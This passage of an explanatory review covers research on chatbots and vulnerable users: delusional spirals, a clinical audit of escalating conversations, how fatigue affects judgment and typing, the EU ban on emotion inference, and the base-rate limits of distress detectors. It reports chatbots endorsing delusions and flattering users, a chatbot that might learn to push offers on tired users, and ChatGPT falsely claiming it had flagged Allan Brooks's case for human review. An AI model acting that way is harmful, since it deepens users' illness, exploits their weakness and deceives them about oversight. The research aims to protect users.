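A high decay rate λ means that influence fades quickly. The model multiplies each total by a coefficient β, which sets the strength of the pathway, and adds the results to the speaker's baseline. For a human message,

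log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β(chatbot to human) × *z*(chatbot to human) + β(human to self) × *z*(human to self).

The equation for a chatbot message has the same form but uses the other two pathways. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. Mehta and colleagues call the running totals latent states, but anyone with the labels and decay rates can calculate them exactly, unlike the hidden states in a POMDP.

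The estimates below are averages across participants. The "odds" columns, calculated from β and λ, give the effect of one delusional message on the first and third turns after it.

| Pathway | β | λ | Half-life in turns | Odds, first turn | Odds, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to human | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | × 1.70 | × 1.10 |
| Human to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | × 3.51 | × 1.06 |
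| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | × 2.60 | × 1.74 |
| Human to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | × 2.13 | × 1.53 |

At the average baselines, one delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion from about 7% to 21%. One from the chatbot raises the user's chance from about 5% to 8%. The human's influence is stronger at first but fades faster, and the chatbot's influence overtakes it after *n* turns, where

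1.25e^(−0.86*n*) = 5.68e^(−1.51*n*), so *n* = ln(5.68/1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3.

From the third turn on, the chatbot's influence on the human is larger than the human's on the chatbot, though both are small by then. The chatbot's influence therefore lasts longer, but its total effect per message is smaller. Summed over all later turns, one delusional message from the human affects the chatbot by 1.6 in log-odds, while one from the chatbot affects the human by 0.9. In the actual logs, the chatbots' average influence on the humans was still higher (0.38 against 0.24), partly because the chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often.

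The chatbot's influence on itself was much larger, averaging 1.09. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence multiplied the odds of a delusion by more than seven. Language models generate each reply from the conversation so far, and a chatbot that has called a user's theory revolutionary tends to stay consistent with that claim. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off sudden increases in delusional content, which chatbots then tend to sustain. They recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

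To test whether chatbots influenced users at all, the researchers refitted the model without the chatbot-to-human pathway. This removed three parameters, which were the pathway's average strength, its variation between people, and its decay rate. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the data, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. Twice the difference is 2,988.49. If the pathway had no effect, this statistic would average about 3 and exceed 16.3 less than once in a thousand times. The result is far too large to be due to chance, but with so many messages, even a modest effect would produce a very large statistic.

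The model also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, and the median conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs has 14 messages. A belief that a user holds from one evening to the next, or for a month, appears only in that user's fixed baseline. The half-lives therefore describe how long influence lasts within a conversation, and a guarantee covering weeks of use would need estimates over longer periods.

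### Vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops

A reply that helps most people can worsen a particular person's illness. For example, reassurance comforts an anxious friend, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may seek it again every hour. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* calls this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop (VAIL), in which replies that each look supportive together strengthen the psychological process behind the user's condition. The audit, SIM-VAIL, tested for such loops in nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, all released in 2024 or 2025.

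Another language model simulated the users. The researchers combined the five vulnerabilities with six aims, such as having a belief validated, getting help with a risky plan, or relying on the chatbot emotionally, to make 30 profiles. Conversations lasted up to ten turns, and a separate model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). When 27 doctors rated a sample of the exchanges, the correlation between their scores and the automated ones was 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation between two doctors' scores (0.41).

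Risk depended on the combination of the simulated user's vulnerability and aim. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally got safer replies, except when they sought dependence on the chatbot or help with something risky. Users without a mental-health vulnerability got safer replies than vulnerable users, even with the same six aims. Newer models mostly scored better than older ones from the same company, though xAI's Grok was an exception.

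Scores rose with turn number, and the researchers sorted the conversations into four types of trajectory:

- In low-risk conversations, scores barely rose.
- In gradual escalation, they climbed turn by turn.
- In early escalation, concerning replies appeared soon after the first turn and continued.
- In recovery, scores rose and then fell.

The four types overlap a good deal. On a measure of how cleanly groups separate, where 1 is perfect, four groups scored 0.323 and three scored 0.305. The types are better understood as convenient divisions of a continuous range than as distinct kinds of conversation. Still, the recovery group shows that a conversation that begins to escalate does not always keep escalating.

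The audit's most informative results come from two experiments on conversations that had gone wrong. In both, the researchers went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more. In one, they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version, and the chatbot's new reply was much safer. In the other, they replaced the chatbot's reply with a better one and let the conversation continue. Replies over the next five turns scored about 0.4 points lower, with no clear sign of the benefit fading. This is experimental support for Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier replies shape its later ones. However, the benefit is small, so a single protective reply may not be enough.

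The rise in risk over time is harder to interpret because the researchers instructed the simulated users to provoke safety failures. Some of the escalation may come from these users pressing harder each turn. Real people also press chatbots for agreement, but they are not usually trying to make them fail. The audit can compare chatbots under pressure, but it does not estimate how often real conversations escalate.

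### Whether chatbots cause the delusions

Technology has long supplied the content of delusions. In 1919 a psychoanalytic paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Radio and television later appeared in delusions without necessarily causing them, and chatbots could be the latest example. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep less, talk to a chatbot all night, and write increasingly grandiose messages. The chatbot's replies would become more grandiose too, so they would predict the person's next message even if they had no effect on it.

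Mehta and colleagues' analysis cannot rule this out because it relies on Granger causality, which means that the chatbot's past messages improve predictions of the user's next message beyond what the user's own past messages allow. They acknowledge that this is necessary but not sufficient for causation. The chatbot's replies will improve the predictions without causing anything if they reflect the progress of a manic episode better than the statistical model's simple summary of the user's messages does.

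Some of the apparent influence could also come from the labelling. The language model that labelled each message also had the three previous messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have led the model to label an ambiguous answer from the user as delusional. About a third of the user messages it labelled as delusional did not seem delusional to most human raters.

All 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study had reported harm or had a family member who did, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. This selection is sensible for studying how spirals unfold, but it leaves no comparison group. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages to these users. If they are just as sycophantic towards people who stay well, sycophancy alone does not explain who becomes deluded. Conversations in which a user dismissed a delusional reply were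 also less likely to reach the researchers, which could make the loop look stronger than it usually is.

Experiments avoid these problems but cover only parts of the loop. SIM-VAIL shows that chatbots respond to what users write and to their own earlier replies. The number task tests the effect on people, as do experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic replies made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict. These effects appear in ordinary volunteers within minutes, so it would be surprising if they were absent in someone prone to delusions after weeks of conversation. Chatbots therefore probably make some delusions worse. Whether they also cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much less certain, and individual cases like Torres's cannot settle it.

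Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to run an experiment that provokes delusions. A trial could more safely compare two protective replies, such as questioning the belief and asking about the distress behind it. The results would help developers, who have fairly good evidence about which replies to avoid but much less about what a chatbot should say instead. Therapists often find that contradicting a delusion does not work, and Mehta and colleagues did not estimate the effect of refusals or corrections.

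## Fatigue: its effect on judgment and its traces in typing and timing

Emotional dependence and delusions usually take weeks to develop, but a person's resistance to a bad suggestion can fall within a day. When Owen wrote to his ex-wife after a double shift, a chatbot that recognised he was tired could have suggested waiting until morning. Whether such a feature is worth building depends on how much being tired weakens judgment and how well a chatbot can detect tiredness.

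### Judgment after a night without sleep

*Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly warned 88 students not to press the Escape key during computer tasks, because this would destroy study data. About a week after the first session, half the students slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked each student to sign a false statement that they had pressed the key. At the first request, 18% of the rested students and 50% of the sleepless ones signed. After a second request to those who had refused, the totals rose to 39% and 68%.

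The odds of signing at the first request were 4.5 times higher for students who had not slept, though with 44 people in each group the data are compatible with anything from 1.7 to 11.8 times. Mood did not explain the difference, since those who signed and those who refused reported similar moods. The effect was larger among students who gave quick, intuitive answers to logic puzzles. Nobody told the students what would happen to them if they signed, so the experiment mainly shows how readily tired people accept a false claim when doing so seems to have few consequences.

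Advice on a screen is closer to a chatbot's influence than an accusation is. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, asked 96 students to estimate distances between European cities. After each first estimate, the student read an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far students moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

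Students gave advice an average weight of 0.43 after a sleepless night and 0.34 after a normal one, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Most of the difference came from a mediocre adviser, whose estimates were off by 55%. Students gave that adviser's advice a weight of 0.34 after a sleepless night and 0.22 after a normal one. With a good adviser, whose estimates were off by 16%, the weights were 0.53 and 0.47, a difference small enough to be chance.

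Taking more advice when tired can be sensible. The sleepless students gained more accuracy from the good adviser than the rested students did, but they distinguished less sharply between good and mediocre advice. If this carries over to chatbots, a tired user may be easier both to mislead and to help with a protective reply.

Milder sleep loss has effects too. *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong and colleagues, 2016) found that people were more likely to absorb misleading information into their memories after one sleepless night, and also after a week with only five hours in bed each night. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* (Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues, 2018) reported a small experiment in which sleepless students were more likely to skip instructions, so written warnings may also be less effective after sleep loss.

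Most of these experiments kept people awake all night, which is more extreme than an ordinary late evening. In *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, Krizan and Curran (2024) call the experimental evidence on confessions preliminary and say researchers have not yet established how tired a person must be before such effects appear.

### Effort and the failed replications of ego depletion

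Psychologists long believed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that resisting one temptation leaves people less able to resist the next, an effect they called ego depletion. If this effect were real and large, a chatbot could weaken even a well-rested user's self-control just by repeatedly making them concentrate or make decisions.

Early results on ego depletion seemed strong. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their own analysis of published studies found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations, but another analysis, which corrected for small-study bias, put it close to zero. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories, then found no reliable effect. Dang (2016) objected in a commentary that the replication's depleting task left out features of the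 original, such as first building a habit that participants then had to override.

In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tested the effect again with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. They found an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of the size they had expected. However, an exploratory analysis suggested a larger effect in people who reported more fatigue.

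Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in real work. Their paper, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their usual urgency rating and to rate cases as more urgent. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had one. The nurses were making trained judgments about other people, so the result might not hold for a user deciding about his own marriage.

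A user model should therefore give more weight to sleep and hours awake than to the number of decisions or messages in a conversation. The depletion studies tested short tasks and ordinary shifts, so they do not contradict the evidence on sleepless nights.

### How fatigue builds and clears

The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes fatigue as a feeling of tiredness combined with reduced or more variable performance. Ergonomics, the study of people at work, has simple equations for it. In the model that Jaber, Givi and Neumann (2013) use in *Incorporating human fatigue and recovery into the learning-forgetting process*, fatigue *F* runs from 0 (fresh) to 1 (exhausted):

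*F* after *t* hours of work = 1 − e^(−*at*)

*F* after a further *r* hours of rest = *F* × e^(−*br*).

The rate *a* sets how fast fatigue builds, and *b* sets how fast it clears. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.6 per hour. Three hours of work bring fatigue to 1 − e^(−0.9) ≈ 0.59. A ten-minute break multiplies this by e^(−0.1), lowering it only to 0.54. Eight hours of rest multiply it by e^(−4.8), which leaves less than 0.01.

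If work resumes after the ten-minute break and fatigue grows from its level at the end of the break, it returns to 0.59 in 26 minutes. At these rates, the break reminders that some laws require chatbots to give would do little to reduce fatigue, though they might interrupt a user who is about to act rashly.

The equations are simple enough for formal checks, including checks of robots with tired human operators, but applying them to a chatbot's users requires more assumptions. A developer would have to decide what *t* counts. The replications suggest that an hour of hard thinking matters less than an hour awake, but if *t* counts hours awake, *a* = 0.3 would make a person 91% exhausted eight hours after getting up, so the rate would have to be much lower. A realistic model also needs a daily rhythm, because alertness depends on the body clock as well as time awake. Finally, *F* is only a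 level of fatigue, so a developer would still have to estimate how much more often a user at *F* = 0.6 accepts a bad suggestion than one at 0.1.

### What typing reveals

A chat service records when each message arrives and how long a session lasts. It can also measure typing speed, deletions and pauses between keys if its app logs keystrokes before the user presses send. Dictated or pasted messages don't provide this typing data.

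The most accurate results come from a demanding laboratory test. *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard* (Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues, 2015) compared how 14 people typed when rested and when groggy after being woken at night. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.93 in one version of the test and 0.91 in another. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen sample of groggy typing above a randomly chosen sample of rested typing, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

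That method used 15-minute samples, and few people type to a chatbot for that long without stopping. *Detection of Mental Fatigue in the General Population* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2022) used the same recordings but samples of only 150 keystrokes, or less than a minute of typing. Its neural network used how long people held each key and the gaps between keys, so it could respond to uneven typing as well as slow typing. The network compared two samples from one person to detect a change of state, and its AUC fell to 0.72. It caught 69% of real changes and flagged 27% of pairs without one. If a fifth of the pairs in a chat service involved a real change, about 61% of the flags would be false.

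Ordinary tiredness is much harder to see in typing speed. In *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed 366 first-year physicians through 45,042 smartphone typing sessions and recorded their sleep with wearable devices. Typing speed peaked about 7.5 hours after waking, at 0.1 standard deviations above the person's average, and fell to 0.1 below it after about 15.3 hours. If speeds follow a bell curve, a late session is slower than a peak session only 56% of the time. Even at the peak, more than 40% of sessions were noticeably slower than the person's average.

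Time of day had a separate effect of similar size, with the fastest typing just before noon. Combining the two would raise the 56% to at most about 61%. Deletions barely changed, perhaps because people delete to rephrase as well as to fix mistakes, and because autocorrect hides some errors. Session length is also ambiguous. *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work* (de Jong, Bonvanie and colleagues, 2020) found that typing in offices changes with time spent on a task, but a long chat may only mean that the user is interested.

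None of these studies tested its detector in conversations with a chatbot. The phone study covered typing in any app but did not record which one. The studies also did not measure whether people who typed as if tired were easier to influence, so it remains an assumption that such typing indicates vulnerability.

### Comparing people with themselves

The physicians' average speeds ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 characters per second. A reading of 3.5 could come from an exhausted fast typist or a fresh slow one, so a detector should compare each reading with the same person's baseline:

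slowing = (usual speed − current speed) / usual standard deviation.

Single readings are noisy, so a change detector keeps a running total across sessions. After each session it adds the slowing, subtracts a small allowance for ordinary variation, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Suppose Owen usually types 4.0 characters per second, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the detector has an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 3.

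| Session | Speed | Slowing | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 (alarm) |

Four slow sessions in a row are very unusual, though no single one of them is. If rested readings are independent and follow a bell curve, this detector gives a false alarm about once in 120 readings. A threshold of 2 would flag Owen one session earlier but give a false alarm about once in 40.

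Acien and colleagues tested a more elaborate detector of this type on simulated sequences of sessions. At the threshold where the rates of missed changes and false alarms were equal, both were 20%, and the detector took three to four sessions to detect a change. It also relied on labelled examples of each person's rested and tired typing, which a chatbot would rarely have.

The slowdown invented for Owen is far larger than the physicians' typical one. A detector tuned to give one false alarm per 100 rested readings would need about 36 readings to respond to a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. If each reading covered half an hour, as in the phone study, that would be 18 hours of typing.

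The baseline can also mislead. Owen started using the chatbot during a separation and a run of double shifts, so his first weeks don't reliably show what he is like when rested. If the system instead keeps updating the baseline, months of short sleep will gradually look normal.

Simpler signals than typing speed may work better. If Owen writes at 1 a.m. and again at 6 a.m., he has slept for less than five hours in between. The chatbot could also ask him how sleepy he is. In the confession experiment, students who rated their sleepiness 6 or 7 out of 7 had 4.5 times the odds of signing, whether or not they had slept. But Krizan and Curran point out that people only partly notice how much sleep loss impairs them, which limits self-reports too.

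### The EU rule on inferring emotions

The EU AI Act restricts some of these measurements. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban that month (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*).

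Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* explains that, under the guidelines, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which include keystroke patterns, and that fatigue and pain count as physical states, not emotions. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) says that inferring emotions from writing falls outside the ban because plain text is not biometric data.

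| At work or in education, a system infers | From keystroke patterns | From plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Anger or another emotion | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Outside the ban |
| Fatigue | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |

If Owen's employer gave him a chatbot, the ban would let it estimate from his typing that he was tired, but not that he was angry. It could still infer anger from his words, which probably show it more clearly. Anger can change how people type, so a keystroke detector might confuse it with fatigue, and the developer would need evidence that the detector measures fatigue. The ban does not apply when Owen uses a chatbot at home for himself, though other laws may.

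### Finding the moment of least resistance

A chatbot that detects fatigue can suggest that the user postpone a difficult decision until morning, or it can offer a subscription while the user is tired. It could learn to do the second without anyone intending it, if its developer trains it to maximise accepted offers and lets it see the time or the user's typing speed. The EU ban on inferring emotions would not prevent this, because the guidelines on the ban do not count fatigue as an emotion.

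One safeguard is to hide the fatigue reading from the model that writes the replies and send it to a separate program that can only delay or withhold the chatbot's requests. The model could still infer fatigue from the time of a message, so the developer should also compare how often the chatbot asks users to buy, sign or disclose something when they seem tired and when they seem rested. If such requests are more common when users are tired, the chatbot may be exploiting their fatigue, even if nobody designed it to.

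## Detecting distress and dependence from what people write

Distress and emotional dependence show more clearly in what people write than in signals like typing speed, which can suggest that someone is tired. A user may mention crying every night, or tell the chatbot that nobody else understands. Both are still difficult to detect, because many people never state their trouble in any one message. And since few users are in serious trouble at any time, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

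### From a message to a decision

Detection has three steps. First, a classifier scores each message for signs such as hopelessness. The system then combines the scores over turns and sessions into an estimate for the person. Finally, it compares the estimate with a threshold and either acts or waits.

Combining matters because small signs add up. Suppose that 5% of users are depressed, and that each of five remarks (about sleeping badly, skipping meals and so on) is four times as common among them as among other users. By Bayes' rule, each remark multiplies the odds by four:

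odds after *n* remarks = (0.05 / 0.95) × 4ⁿ.

One remark raises the probability of depression from 5% to 17%, and five such remarks together raise it to 98%. A system that scores each message separately gets 17% every time, so it never acts.

The 98% is too high because the remarks overlap. Someone with a new baby sleeps badly, loses concentration and skips meals, all for the same reason. If each remark after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.5, five remarks give 52%, still three times the figure for one.

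### The same five signs, together or spread out

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether chatbots respond to signs that build up like this. With three mental-health support workers in London, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend. They made nine scenarios by adding five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse at one of three levels of severity. Each scenario had two versions, one with all five signs in the last message and one with a sign in every fifth message. The rest of the user's text was identical.

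A language model graded each chatbot's reply at turn 21 on a five-step scale, from ignoring the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had independently chosen the response that each scenario called for, and when they disagreed, the researchers used the weaker response as the standard. The results cover more than 7,400 conversations.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
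|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both versions. Only one of them, in one scenario, thought less of a response was needed when the signs were spread out.

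Every model had the whole conversation as input, so missing information does not explain the weaker replies. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 often suggested support, but the support workers judged its suggestions too weak. It may have failed to detect the pattern, or detected it but prioritized the task. The test graded only replies, so it can't show which happened. A classifier that reads one message at a time has less information than any of these models, because at turn 21 its input includes only the fifth sign.

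Peart and colleagues ran the models without the extra instructions, safety classifiers and memory that commercial products add, so real products may do better. But real users may spread their remarks over weeks instead of 21 turns. Professional risk assessors have made the same mistake. Peart and colleagues cite a British government analysis of domestic homicides, which found six cases where practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

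### When detection fails within a conversation

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted ten-turn conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A language model rated all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The average score for crisis detection rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three.

The averages hide some low scores at individual turns. In a scripted conversation with a lonely retiree who was coming to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell from 10 at the first turn to 4.0 at the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 9.9. The early scores were perfect because there was no crisis to miss, and the script introduced ambiguous signs only later, so the drop doesn't show that GPT-4o lost track as the conversation lengthened.

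When the crisis was present from the start, the scores began low and rose. GPT-4o scored 6.0 on the first message from a suicidal user and caught up around the ninth or tenth turn, after the user had become fully explicit. With a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, it averaged 3.6 at the second and third turns. Ambiguous signs therefore explain both patterns better than length does. The scores need independent confirmation because Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring tool, and nobody has yet validated the tool against human raters.

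### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Real users write less predictably than scripted ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audits 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The Ash app has two layers of protection against suicide and self-harm. The conversational model can offer crisis contacts itself. Separately, a two-stage classifier reads only the user's text. A fast first stage flags anything possibly relevant, and a slower language model then checks the flags. If the language model confirms a flag, the app shows a banner with crisis contacts.

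For the audit, another language model read every conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed the conversations it flagged that the classifier had missed. They confirmed 80 cases. In 77 of these, the conversational model had offered crisis contacts anyway, which is a good reason to have two layers.

The classifier alone performed much worse. It caught 456 of the conversations that the auditing model flagged. Even if all 456 were real cases, it missed 80 of 536 real cases, or 15%. If only 1% of the 20,000 conversations contained a real case, it missed 80 of 200, or about 40%.

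The 1% comes from a random sample of 600 conversations. Clinicians read them without seeing any automated labels and found six cases. The auditing model had flagged all six, along with five conversations that contained no such risk, so 6 of its 11 flags were correct. With so few cases, the result is compatible with a detector that finds only 54% of such cases.

### Signs of dependence, in users' messages and in the replies

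A single sentence can reveal suicidal thoughts, but it usually takes a series of messages to recognise dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 Character.AI and Replika transcripts donated by 110 adults. Human annotators marked the users' messages for 14 behaviours that may signal overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion or letting it decide whether an emotion is justified.

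At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, and five transcripts contained about 61% of the marked messages. The annotators found harm connected with the relationship in 10.5% of transcripts. A single marked message is therefore weak evidence. The most common behaviour, sharing one's private life, is also what many people use a companion for.

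Nguyen and colleagues then tested how well three openly available language models could detect the same behaviours. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged instances that are correct) and recall (the share of real instances found). For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one setup scored 0.70 or higher. The best score for emotional dependence was 0.78.

In use, the alarms would be right far less often than that suggests. The test had four negative examples for every positive one, but only 178 of the 12,726 messages in the transcripts showed emotional dependence. If precision and recall were both 0.78 in the test, the detector wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the negatives. At the rate of dependence in the transcripts, about 17% of its alarms would be right. The true figure may be higher, because half of the test's negatives were deliberately difficult, or lower,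 because the models could read up to five later messages, which a live detector doesn't have.

No setup detected users saying they had no need to talk to other people, or users compulsively returning to the chatbot. These behaviours are the closest to isolation and loss of control, and the transcripts contained only six instances of them. Compulsive returning may be easier to detect from when someone opens the app.

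A developer can also monitor the chatbot's replies. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for eight behaviours in replies, such as claiming emotions, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, or presenting the chatbot as better than human company. In their best system, a lightweight classifier selects replies that may show these behaviours and a language model checks them. Its precision averaged 0.86 and its recall 0.76 across the behaviours, on replies that a person had labelled. It flagged 1.5% of replies in a sample of general chats and 14.9% in the logs of people with delusional conversations.

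This approach avoids diagnosing users and monitors the part of the conversation that the developer controls. It does not measure harm, though, and Akpinar and colleagues say researchers still have to establish which patterns predict harm.

When a chatbot reply in the delusional conversations showed a flagged behaviour, the next reply showed the same behaviour 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as its overall rate would predict. The effect was smallest for claims of emotion and largest for encouraging attachment. The chatbot's earlier replies could be influencing its later ones, an effect Mehta and colleagues measured, but the same pattern would also arise if some conversations were full of such replies and others had none. Either way, five flags in a row are much weaker evidence than five independent flags.

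### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI's estimate for heightened emotional attachment, 0.15% of weekly users, is also its estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning, as Peart and colleagues note. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of affected users, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 99% of the rest. Among a million users:

- 1,500 are affected, and the detector flags 1,350 of them.
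- 998,500 are not affected, and it flags 9,985 of them.

The share of alarms that are right is 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%.

With 700 million users, this would mean about 7.9 million alarms a week, 7 million of them false. Finding every affected user would raise the share of correct alarms to only 13%. To make half the alarms correct, the developer would have to raise specificity to about 99.86%.

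The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common real cases are. When 1% of conversations contained a real case, 55% of the alarms from the model that audited Ash were correct. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.15%, about 15% would be correct. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At one in a thousand, about 8% of the alarms from a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct.

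The prevalence is also uncertain, because measuring it requires a detector. The detector above flags 1.1% of users when 0.15% are affected, so a company that simply counted flags would overestimate prevalence more than sevenfold. Georgetown Law criticises OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges, which makes it hard for outsiders to check for such errors.

### Why a second alarm helps less than expected

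Waiting for a second alarm removes fewer false alarms when errors have a lasting cause, as they often do. If the detector's errors were independent from week to week, only 1% of the users it wrongly flagged would be flagged again. But a novelist may write about despair every week, and a crisis-line volunteer may ask for advice about suicidal callers. Suppose that half of the false alarms come from people like these, who set off the detector every time. The table follows the same million users and counts those with an alarm at every check so far.

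| Checks so far | Affected users | Unaffected, errors independent | Alarms right | Unaffected, half the errors persistent | Alarms right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 2 | 1,215 | 100 | 92% | 5,017 | 19% |
| 3 | 1,094 | 1 | 99.9% | 4,993 | 18% |

When errors are persistent, the third check makes detection slightly worse, because it misses some affected users and still flags the novelists. Comparing people's writing with their own baseline, as with typing speed, would stop the weekly alarms about the novelist, but it has the same weakness: if someone signs up during a bad period, their baseline reflects that period.

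Running the same model again on the same text adds even less. This follows from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a validation study of VERA-MH, an automated test of how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Bentley and colleagues generated 90 conversations between simulated users and three chatbots. Three clinicians and four language models rated the chatbot's behaviour in each conversation. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

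| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| Each judge with the clinicians' consensus | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| The four judges with one another | 0.78 |
| Each judge with itself over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The judges agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed among themselves, which supports using them to compare chatbots. But a judge that makes a mistake will usually repeat it on the next run, so a different model provides a more independent check than a rerun. Different evidence, such as the user's answer to a direct question, is probably a better check than a different model.

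The clinicians' ratings are an imperfect standard. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was that one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The simulated users were also poor at hiding their distress when instructed to. Clinicians' ratings of how openly these users disclosed distress matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. The study therefore provides limited evidence about users whose distress is hardest to detect.

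### Allan Brooks's transcripts

Some conversations are so extreme that base rates hardly matter. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words.

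According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, a former OpenAI researcher took a sample of 200 messages from a user named Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and ran classifiers on it that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for studying emotional well-being among ChatGPT users. The classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. They may also mark a good deal of harmless agreement, so comparing these percentages with those for users who stayed well would show how much of this is specific to delusional conversations.

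The flagged conversation went on for weeks, but Adler applied the classifiers only afterwards, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI received alarms at the time and ignored them. Futurism reported that OpenAI had not said whether it used these classifiers. A classifier can protect users only if someone runs it during the conversation and has decided in advance how to respond to a high score.

Brooks eventually asked ChatGPT to report their conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT generated replies stating that it had done so and that the case was marked for human review. It can do neither, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological impact on him, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Very few unaffected people would send such a message, so it is much better evidence than a classifier's score.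 Training support staff to recognise these reports could cost less than improving the detector.

### Indirect expression and concealment

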